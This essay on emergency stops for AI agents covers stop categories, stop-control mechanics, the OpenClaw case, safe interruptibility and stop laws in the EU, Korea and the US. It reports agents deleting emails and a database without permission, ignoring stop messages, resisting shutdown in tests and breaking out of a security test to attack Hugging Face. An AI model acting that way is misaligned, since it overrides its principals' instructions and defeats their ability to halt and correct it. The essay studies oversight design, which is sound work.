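Engineers who build industrial machines have long had to choose between stopping them abruptly and stopping them in an orderly way. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists them for the company's robot arms. The software equivalents in the table are analogies, since the standard covers only machines.

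| Category | What the machine does | Nearest software equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once | Force-kill the process or pull the plug |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses power | Finish or undo the current operation, save the agent's place, then end the process and its access |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps its power | Pause the agent with its memory and credentials intact |

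The manual for the IRC5 robot controller gives an example of a category 1 stop. In *Protective stop and emergency stop*, the robot's motors brake it, and the controller cuts their power after about one second. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, so the motors can't help with the braking.

JVL's *Emergency stop considerations* says that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, and must override every other function. *Stop Category*, from wenglor, confirms that category 2 is not meant for dangerous situations, presumably because a machine that still has power can move again. By this standard, the pause button in an agent's window is not an emergency stop, because a paused agent keeps the ability to do everything it could do before.

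Killing an agent's process may not stop everything it started, the way cutting the power stops a robot arm, because its tasks on other computers can continue after the process ends. An agent's ability to act comes mostly from its credentials, so revoking them is often closer to cutting the power. A good category 1 stop for an agent would give it a moment to tidy up, then kill the process and revoke the credentials.

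The time allowed for a category 1 stop has to be short, because the stop relies on the same program that may be misbehaving. Operating systems handle this by asking a program to exit and killing it if it doesn't. According to OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, an interrupted run normally gets two seconds to deliver its partial reply during an orderly shutdown.

### Safe states and a half-finished migration

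A halted system is in a safe state if it does no further harm and leaves nothing dangerously half-finished. The Waymo cars that stopped in the middle of intersections met at most the first requirement, because a stationary car there still obstructs traffic.

A database migration, which moves data from one layout to another, shows the difficulty for agents. Suppose an online shop keeps a million customers' addresses in its customer table and wants to move them to a separate address table. The agent takes the shop offline and works in 100 batches of 10,000 customers, copying each batch's addresses to the new table and then erasing them from the old one. When it finishes, it starts a new version of the shop's software, which reads the new table.

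If someone kills the agent after batch 40, 400,000 addresses are in the new table and 600,000 are in the old one. Each version of the software can find only the addresses in its own table, so the shop can't reopen properly with either. No data is missing and the agent is doing nothing, but the shop loses sales until someone finishes or reverses the migration. If the agent stopped partway through a batch, that person also has to work out which customers in the batch it had already moved.

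There are at least three ways to make the migration safer to stop:

- **One transaction.** The database treats the whole migration as a single change and undoes it if the agent disappears halfway. This can block other work for a long time, and some databases, such as MySQL, can't undo most changes to a table's structure this way.
- **Recorded batches.** The agent finishes its current batch, notes the number and exits. The shop stays offline, but whoever takes over knows exactly where to continue.
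- **Copy first, erase later.** The agent copies all the addresses and leaves the old ones alone until the new software has worked for a week. The shop can stop the copying at any point and reopen with the old version.

The third option uses some storage but is usually the best, because it makes stopping safe at almost any moment. Someone has to choose it before the migration starts.

With recorded batches, the right stop depends on what has gone wrong. If the supervisor is merely unsure about the migration, waiting for a clean exit from a 20-second batch does little harm. But if the agent is erasing 500 addresses a second without copying them, waiting for the batch to end could destroy 10,000. The supervisor therefore needs both an immediate stop and one that waits for the batch to end, and must understand the problem well enough to choose between them quickly.

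### Following a stop through an agent

An agent consists of a model, a program that calls the model and runs its tools, credentials for other services, and the machine that runs the program. A supervisor can try to stop the agent at any of these parts.

An operator can send a **chat message** asking the model to stop. The model has to receive the message, interpret it correctly and act on it, so this control depends on the same model that has just gone wrong.

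An **interrupt in the program** is an out-of-band stop, meaning it ends the run through a channel that doesn't depend on the agent reading or obeying a message. The program still has to be working and have a record of everything the agent has started.

A supervisor can **cut the agent's access** even without being able to reach its machine. But some services check only a token's signature and expiry date, so a revoked token may keep working until it expires. If other software, such as a shop's checkout, uses the same credential, revoking it may stop that software too.

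**Shutting down the machine** stops everything running on it but doesn't stop work on other machines. Some of the stopped work may start again when the machine restarts.

Each stop can miss sub-agents (helpers the main agent has started) and work that is queued or already dispatched.

| | Chat message | Program interrupt | Cut in access | Machine shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | Continue unless the agent stops them | Depends on the command | Continue if they have other credentials | Continue if they run elsewhere |
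| Queued jobs | Usually stay in the queue | Depends on the command | Fail if they need the credential | May run after a restart |
| Scheduled tasks | Stay scheduled | Usually stay scheduled | Start, then fail if they need the credential | May run after a restart |
| Requests already sent | Take effect | Take effect | Usually take effect | Take effect |

Whether an interrupt reaches sub-agents can depend on which command sends it. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that typing "/stop" in the chat ends the current work, clears its queue and cancels its active sub-agents. The software command "chat.abort" leaves the sub-agents running unless the caller specifies which run to stop. A developer who connected a stop button to "chat.abort" and tested it only on an agent without sub-agents could miss this.

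Even the broader command isn't instantaneous, and OpenClaw warns that cleanup may continue after a request is acknowledged. The command reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop. Background processes that the agent started need a separate kill command. The documentation advises asking the agent to run it, so the supervisor is again relying on a chat message to stop those processes.

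A stop button may do less than it appears to. When a user clicks stop on an agent in the workplace chat service Slack, the service halts the text appearing on the screen and notifies the app behind the agent. According to Slack's *agent session stopped*, the app's developer has to write the code that ends the agent's work. If that code is missing or faulty, the user sees the text freeze while the agent keeps working.

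Putting a computer to sleep may only postpone a scheduled task. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement of recurring tasks in Cowork, its general-purpose agent for desktop computers. If the computer is asleep when a task is due, Cowork skips the task, then runs it automatically once the computer wakes up. This is convenient for a weekly report, but it means that closing the laptop is not a reliable way to prevent a task.

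A stop control doesn't help once a request has been sent. An agent deleted PocketOS's live database in nine seconds, and even a perfect stop button would have saved nothing after that. Such cases need approval beforehand, or a service that delays the deletion.

### The OpenClaw case, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions from her phone. The agent had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to".

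Willison reproduces Yue's posts of 23 February 2026 about the result and describes her screenshot of the chat. The agent began moving emails to the trash in bulk. One command included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a list to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to clear out everything old.

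Yue couldn't stop the OpenClaw agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes a message she later sent the agent, saying she couldn't get it to stop until she killed all the processes on the host computer. The agent reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue wrote that the deletions began because the agent lost her original instruction during compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary to fit the model's text limit. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered this process. Claude Code users can also lose an instruction during compaction.

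The agent explained the deletions differently. When Yue asked whether it remembered the rule about approval, it replied that it did and had violated it. But her question had just restated the rule, so the reply is poor evidence of what was in the agent's context during the deletions. Yue's explanation is more plausible, though confirming it would require the full session log.

OpenClaw's code suggests why Yue's stop messages failed, which the lost instruction doesn't explain. The program compared each incoming message with a list of words that halted a run without involving the model. Before a change recorded in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the list had six entries: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The message had to consist of one of these words alone, or of the command "/stop". None of Yue's messages did, so the program would have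 passed them to the model as ordinary conversation. This is an inference, because Yue gave no reason in her posts, the project didn't give this explanation, and it isn't known which version she was running.

PC Gamer (2026) reports that another user told Yue on X that "stop" by itself would have worked. The article also raises the possibility that the episode wasn't real, partly because it seemed odd that she hadn't tried the word alone. That seems less odd given that alarmed people rarely stick to single words, and nothing in a chat window shows that "stop" works as a control but "stop don't do anything" does not.

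The next release, version 2026.2.24, recognised all three of her phrases and began to accept exclamation marks and stop words in other languages (OpenClaw, 2026). The match still has to be exact, probably so that a request containing the word "stop" doesn't end a run by accident. The later documentation lists 20 English phrases, and "stop deleting my emails" isn't one of them. A visible stop button on the phone would be more dependable than a longer list.

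Yue called the episode a rookie mistake and said that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. Her supervision was still much better than most. She questioned the deletions while they were happening and objected within a minute of asking about them. In terms of the intervention chain, she noticed the problem, understood it and issued a stop, but she still lost hundreds of emails because the stop didn't take effect.

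### A timing example

The number of emails lost in a case like this depends on how fast the agent deletes them and how long each step takes:

emails lost = deletion rate × (time to notice + understand + reach the control + stop)

Suppose an agent deletes five emails a second. The supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice the problem, 15 to understand it and 60 to reach the computer, and the stop takes another 2 seconds to work. In those 87 seconds, the agent deletes 435 emails. The table shows the effect of an out-of-band stop on the phone, which takes 3 seconds to reach, and of a limit of one deletion every two seconds.

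| Arrangement | Total time | Deletions per second | Emails lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the computer | 87 s | 5 | 435 |
| Stop on the phone | 30 s | 5 | 150 |
| Stop at the computer, with the limit | 87 s | 0.5 | about 44 |
| Stop on the phone, with the limit | 30 s | 0.5 | 15 |

The limit alone saves more emails than the phone alone. The phone shortens only the time it takes to reach the control, but the limit also slows deletions while the supervisor is noticing and understanding the problem. With the phone stop, those two steps take 25 of the 30 seconds, so a faster button would hardly help.

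A stop control that fails without showing it can be worse than none, because the supervisor loses time trying to use it. If the supervisor first spends three minutes sending chat messages that the agent ignores, as Yue did, the agent deletes another 900 emails, raising the total from 435 to 1,335. A stop control should therefore report promptly whether it has worked, so that the supervisor knows when to try another way of stopping the agent.

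Speed limits also slow down permitted work. An agent with permission to delete 5,000 old newsletters would need about 17 minutes at full speed, but 2 hours and 47 minutes at a limit of one deletion every two seconds. A speed limit also helps only if someone is watching. At the same rate, an agent can still delete 14,400 emails while its supervisor sleeps for eight hours. A cap on the total, such as 50 deletions before the agent has to ask, limits the loss to 50 emails however long the supervisor takes to respond.

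### Learning from interruptions

Using a stop control can also affect the later behavior of a system that learns from experience. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong examined whether a system that learns from rewards would come to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, and fetching earns a larger reward. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back inside. The robot loses the reward for that trip and may learn to stay indoors, even though its owners would rather it kept going out despite the interruptions.

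In an invented example, a robot earns 6 points for sorting indoors and 10 for fetching something from outside, but interruptions make it return with nothing on half of its trips. Trips therefore earn 5 points on average, so a robot that learns from this average stays indoors and sorts.

Whether it does learn from the average depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, both keep a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. After each step they move the score towards a target:

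Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a), taken over all actions a

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. In Sarsa, a′ is the action taken next, even if an interruption forced it. Suppose γ is 1 and the robot has just gone outside, where fetching is worth 10 and returning empty-handed is worth 0. Sarsa's target is 10 on half the trips and 0 on the others, so its score for going out settles around 5. Q-learning always uses the value of the better action, so its score is 10, and the robot goes out.

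Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense. In the long run, it learns to behave as if no interruptions will occur, so it has no learned reason to avoid them, or to seek them out when they lead to something rewarding. They also showed that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to base its target on an action the robot would have chosen instead of the one forced on it. The proofs require some trips to go uninterrupted, because the robot can't learn the value of a trip it never finishes.

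The result removes one incentive to resist a stop, but doesn't show that AI agents in general will accept one. It treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behavior, not as a fact about the world that the robot can plan around. A language model already has information about shutdown from its training text, even if no one has interrupted it, and developers mostly train such models with other methods. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. A stop that needs the model's cooperation is therefore a weak safeguard, even if most models cooperate most of the time.

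### The Singapore Consensus on interruptibility

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and universities. The eighth of the ten principles in its companion report on agents is interruptibility, which means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls.

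The principle divides the work among three groups:

- **Developers** build stop controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. They also provide a way to redirect an agent without ending the whole job, and a range of responses from slowing the agent down to isolating it and shutting it off.
- **Deployers**, the organisations that put the agent to use, decide how serious a problem has to be to trigger each response.
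- **Whoever controls the environment** in which the agent runs is responsible for reversing its effects when necessary, as well as halting it.

Putting the stop control outside the reasoning loop would have addressed the likely cause of Yue's failed stop messages. In a case study on OpenClaw that Bengio and colleagues cite, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority similarly recommends running kill switches on a separate control system that the agent can't alter.

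A stop control is also easier to use when it offers a range of responses, because a supervisor who can only kill an agent may hesitate to act on a suspicion. Bengio and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts by limiting how often the agent can use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch from which the agent can't recover. In the timing example, limiting tool use alone would cut the loss from 435 emails to about 44.

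No one can fully meet the requirement to reverse an agent's actions "at any point". The Daily Star mentions another OpenClaw user, the software engineer Chris Boyd, whose agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages. Software can restore a trashed email, but it can't undo a message once the recipient has read it. Stopping at any point can also leave a migration half-finished. The word "safely" in the definition presumably covers this, but the principle doesn't define a safe state, so developers have to define one for each task.

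The companion report collects guidance and examples of industry practice but doesn't test how well the controls work. It excludes agents that function as designed but pursue the wrong goals. It also leaves the retirement of agents to future work. Retiring an agent includes revoking its credentials and ending its sub-agents and background tasks, which an emergency stop also has to deal with.

### Resuming after a stop

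After the emergency stop button on a factory machine is released, the machine stays stopped until someone restarts it with a separate command. Brooks's undersea manipulator from 1978 worked the same way.

OpenClaw, by contrast, resumes interrupted work by default. When it shuts down normally, it records which sessions were working, and at the next start it prompts each interrupted agent to inspect the current state and continue. It can't record this after a crash or a forced kill, but at the next start it still finds recently unfinished runs and resumes them. Queued messages run afterwards, and scheduled jobs keep their own timetable. If OpenClaw runs as a background service, the operating system may restart it within moments of the kill.

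Resuming interrupted work on restart is helpful after a power cut, but after a deliberate kill it could restart the work someone meant to stop. The documentation describes a later version than the one Yue was using, so it doesn't show what would have happened to her agent in February. An administrator can now keep the old work stopped by labelling each period of operation with a token and changing the token before the next start. But people have to know about this setting before an emergency or remember to look it up during one.

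A safer way to resume is to treat the stop as final until someone decides otherwise. Before that decision, the supervisor would need to:

1. Confirm that sub-agents, background processes, queued jobs and scheduled tasks have stopped too.
2. Find out what the agent changed, using the mail server's or database's own records instead of the agent's summary.
3. Reverse the damage where possible, and finish or undo anything left halfway.
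4. Remove the cause of the problem, including false or harmful entries in the agent's memory.
5. Restart with narrower access, or with a lower limit on speed and total changes.

The second step matters most when the agent was stopped in the middle of a request. Suppose it sent a supplier $2,000 and someone stopped it before the bank replied. The agent's log shows a payment attempt but no result. If the resumed agent treats the payment as failed and sends it again, the supplier is paid twice. Payment systems often guard against this with an idempotency token, a unique label on each request that lets the bank recognise a repeat and ignore it. Without one, a person has to check the account before the agent continues.

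Bengio and colleagues observe that in the major platforms' approval systems, a paused agent can resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. The same rule suits an emergency stop, where the case for continuing is weaker because something has already gone wrong. The record should state who decided to resume and what they checked, since otherwise they may click through the prompt without checking anything.

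After the deletions, Yue's agent promised that they wouldn't happen again and wrote a rule into its memory requiring it to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. But the new rule was still text that the model had to read and follow, like the instruction that compaction had removed. Read-only access to the inbox would have let the agent suggest which emails to delete without being able to delete any.

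## Who may stop a system, and what the law requires

Summer Yue owned the agent she was trying to stop, so nobody questioned her right to stop it. In an organisation, the person who sees a problem may not know whether they are allowed to halt the system. Even when everyone is allowed to halt it, people may fail to act, for example because each assumes that somebody else will.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes surveillance video in which riders pass him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

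The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to press emergency buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the stop button within about two minutes. News coverage of the death may have helped as much as the campaign, but either way people seem to have learned that pressing the button was up to them.

### Four questions about any stop

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that stopping a system requires rules and institutions as well as a device. Those rules have to settle four questions, which get harder to answer as the system gets more complicated.

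| Question | Escalator | Oil refinery | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | The whole machine, at once | The plant, in a set order, because an abrupt halt can release dangerous material | Parts of the system, while others may keep running |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | In California, the qualified operator in charge | The developer, the user's organisation and the cloud provider each control a part |
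| What evidence justifies a stop? | A visible danger | Readings beyond limits set in advance | Mostly whatever the responsible company decides |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Everyone's | That of trained staff and regulators | Divided among the developer, the organisation and its users |

The last two questions are easy to confuse. Suppose a customer emails an online shop at midnight to report that its agent has paid the same refund three times. The shop needs to know whether one triple refund justifies halting all refunds. It also needs to know whether the engineer on duty may act on the customer's report alone or has to wait for the finance department to confirm it.

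At a refinery, the worker who smells gas may not have the authority to shut down the unit. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one.

Letting everyone stop an agent carries a different risk. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Something other than the agent therefore has to check who is giving the command.

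In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The dispute was over who should decide to cut off access, and on what evidence. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass. The government had used export controls because no American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

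### Six ways a stop can fail

Perez sets out six scenarios, most of them hypothetical:

- An agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and the completed trades are slow and costly to unwind.
- An agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child, who has no account and no manual switch to press.
- An agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Someone halts the agent, but the plants take days to recover.
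- A system gets around a safeguard in order to cause catastrophic harm, conceals the evidence that would justify stopping it and resists being stopped.
- An assistant drifts beyond its task through a series of steps that each look reasonable, so no single step triggers a stop.
- A pilot continues an unstable landing approach although the rules require another attempt.

The drifting assistant may be the easiest for software to catch. Perez cites a study in which a monitor flagged about 95% of such violations, on average almost four steps before they happened.

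The pilot's case is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a trained supervisor. Pilots have the authority, the training and a clear rule, yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. Pilots who continue usually land safely, but the 90% rate used in the worked example of the intervention chain for supervisors acting on problems they understand may be far too high.

### What stopped 241 harmful AI systems, and what didn't stop 972

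Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to find out how often anything stops a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified the same 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. Perez had fixed the categories in advance, and settled disagreements by set rules or personal judgement. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

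No stop occurred in 972 of them, or 80%. The other 241 ended in various ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The kill switch of popular imagination was thus the least common way to stop a system, at 13% of stops.

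However, the 80% isn't a failure rate for stop controls, because the database depends on public reports and a stop that quietly prevents harm rarely gets reported. Many of the entries also concern deepfakes, misinformation and biased classification, where there may be no running agent to interrupt. Nor does a recorded stop mean anyone prevented the original harm. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its test programme after the Tempe crash as a stop, but doesn't count a shopping centre's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child. The coding rules exclude withdrawals that follow a completed harm, so it's hard to see why Uber's suspension counts.

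The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. The 80% is less impressive than it looks, because two coders who both usually answer "no stop" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for agreement on what stopped the system. With observed agreement of 80%, this implies chance agreement of about 63%, since (0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.46. The models therefore got slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa for feasibility was only 0.32.

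Both models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five. The main result still looks fairly solid, since 83% of the 677 incidents that the models coded identically throughout had no stop.

The reasons for the missing stops are less certain. In 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez finds that legal authority was lacking in 506 and technology in 126. Perez concludes that for most harms the problem is more legal than technical. But one coding rule automatically treated deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases.

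The result was the reverse for systems that acted over several steps with little supervision. Technology was missing in 30 of 35 such cases, and legal authority was missing in five. Only six of the 30 involved software agents, and nearly all the rest involved vehicles or robots. Six cases are too few to show what usually goes wrong when someone needs to stop a coding or office agent.

### The EU's five oversight duties

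Perez also surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found a binding requirement to stop anything in only seven. The EU's AI Act is one of them. Its Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to make sure that the people who oversee it can do five things:

1. **Monitor it.** They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to spot anomalies and unexpected behaviour.
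2. **Stay aware of automation bias.** They must be able to keep in mind that people tend to rely too much on a system's output.
3. **Interpret the output.** They must be able to read it correctly, with whatever tools are available for this.
4. **Override it.** They must be able to decide against using the system, or to disregard or reverse its output.
5. **Stop it.** They must be able to intervene or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

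The duties match the intervention chain fairly well. Monitoring covers displaying and noticing a problem, interpretation covers understanding it, and the last two duties cover responding to it. The second duty is the least likely to achieve much, because neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. The fifth has no time limit, and the Act doesn't define a safe state.

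An organisation that deploys such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Article 26(5) also requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority.

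If a bank's credit-scoring system starts to reject nearly everyone from one district, the bank has to suspend it. Other banks that use the same product can continue until they notice the problem themselves or an authority acts. Authorities can require a provider to withdraw or recall a system, but may allow up to 15 working days to do so. They can't order anyone to press the stop button that Article 14 requires.

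Perez mainly criticises the Act for requiring a stop control without settling who in the organisation may order its use, what evidence they need or who may restart the system. This is mostly fair, although the requirement to give overseers authority partly answers the first point. The deployer also judges for itself whether there is a risk, with help from the provider's instructions.

These duties cover only high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and the operation of critical infrastructure. The second is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that writes code or pays refunds normally belongs to neither group, but it would probably be covered if a company used it to rank job applicants.

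The duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Emergency shutdown in Korea and the United States

South Korea has had an emergency shutdown provision since 2020. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

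However, the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown that the company has no means to carry out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the government, with no dedicated body to use it, would work in an emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system, though it allows funding for research into implementing the older law's shutdown.

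The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require operators to build in the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. It covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at cloud-computing prices, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

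The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Examples include a system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

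| | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Korea, Article 60 | US AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies build a stop? | Yes, for high-risk systems | No, the minister may only recommend it | Yes, for the largest systems |
| Who can have a running system stopped? | The assigned overseer or the deployer | The head of any central government agency | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What triggers it? | The deployer has reason to suspect a risk | Imminent harm to life or body | A covered incident has occurred |
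| Does it set conditions for restarting? | No | No | No |
| Status in late 2026 | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | In force | In committee |

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 30 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January.

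The bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing, which could be a large gap. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of an internal security test, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast also describes this as the breach behind the bill, but that is unlikely, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

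### Green's objection to oversight rules

Some critics think laws like Article 14 can do harm even when organisations obey them. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that people can't perform the oversight that most of them require. Requiring human oversight then makes a flawed system look acceptable, and an agency can adopt it without first showing that it works. When the system does harm, the blame falls on the overseer. The researchers Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang call a person in this position a "liability sponge".

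Green wrote about government algorithms, most of which advise an official who makes the final decision. The objection seems stronger for a person on the loop, because the system acts without waiting for that person's decision.

The strength of this argument depends on what would happen without the oversight rule. Suppose a system causes 100 harms a year and a supervisor prevents 30 of them, as in the worked example. If the organisation would use the system anyway, the supervisor is worth having. But if regulators would have rejected the system without a supervisor, the oversight rule has led to 70 harms a year that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt a system, that it suits the task and that the proposed oversight works.

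Other researchers offer partial replies. Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight is sometimes impossible. They argue that it can work if an organisation deliberately assigns and trains people for it, divides the work among them and judges the oversight by whether harm falls. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price want lawmakers to specify what the human is for, such as correcting errors or explaining decisions, before they require one. Perez would rely less on the human, because some machines can stop themselves first and call a person afterwards.

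None of these replies shows that oversight works as organisations usually practise it. They describe conditions under which it might work, which is close to what Green asks for. An organisation could answer the objection by planting failures, as Anthropic did with its testers, and publishing how many its supervisors caught.

### What to settle before a system runs overnight

Because so little law applies, an organisation has to write most of the rules itself, as the online shop would if it let its agent pay refunds overnight.

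The shop first has to name the person on call, and a deputy in case that person doesn't answer. Both people need working access to the agent and the payment service, because stopping one may not stop the other. Warehouse staff and customers also need a way to reach them and a prompt reply. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked, but they saw no response, so about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

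The shop also has to plan for a night when nobody answers an alert. In 1898, the Metropolitan Railway in London required a driver who had set off a warning charge on the track to treat the lack of a further signal as a danger signal. The shop could similarly have its payment software suspend refunds if an alert goes unanswered for ten minutes. That would restore the safe default that on-the-loop operation removes.

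Next, the shop has to decide when the person on call may stop the agent without permission. Say a needless stop costs $500 in late refunds and staff time, and a real fault that runs until morning costs $20,000. If p is the chance that there is a real fault, and a stop would prevent the whole loss, stopping is the cheaper choice when

p × $20,000 > (1 − p) × $500

This holds whenever p is above about 2.4%. The person should therefore stop the agent on a weak suspicion, without waking a manager first, even though many of these stops will be needless. If the manager complains about needless stops, the person will hesitate to make the next one, so the shop should promise in writing not to blame anyone for a stop made in good faith. For a job that is dangerous to interrupt, a needless stop might also cost $20,000. The threshold then rises to 50%, and asking for a second opinion makes sense if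 there is time.

Restarting should take more evidence than stopping. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before investigators had established the cause. It lifted the order in November 2020, but each aircraft still needed specified corrections before it could fly. The shop could let the person on call stop the agent without approval, but require a second person, such as the finance manager, to confirm that someone has found and fixed the fault before the agent restarts. Refunds can wait overnight if the second person is unavailable.
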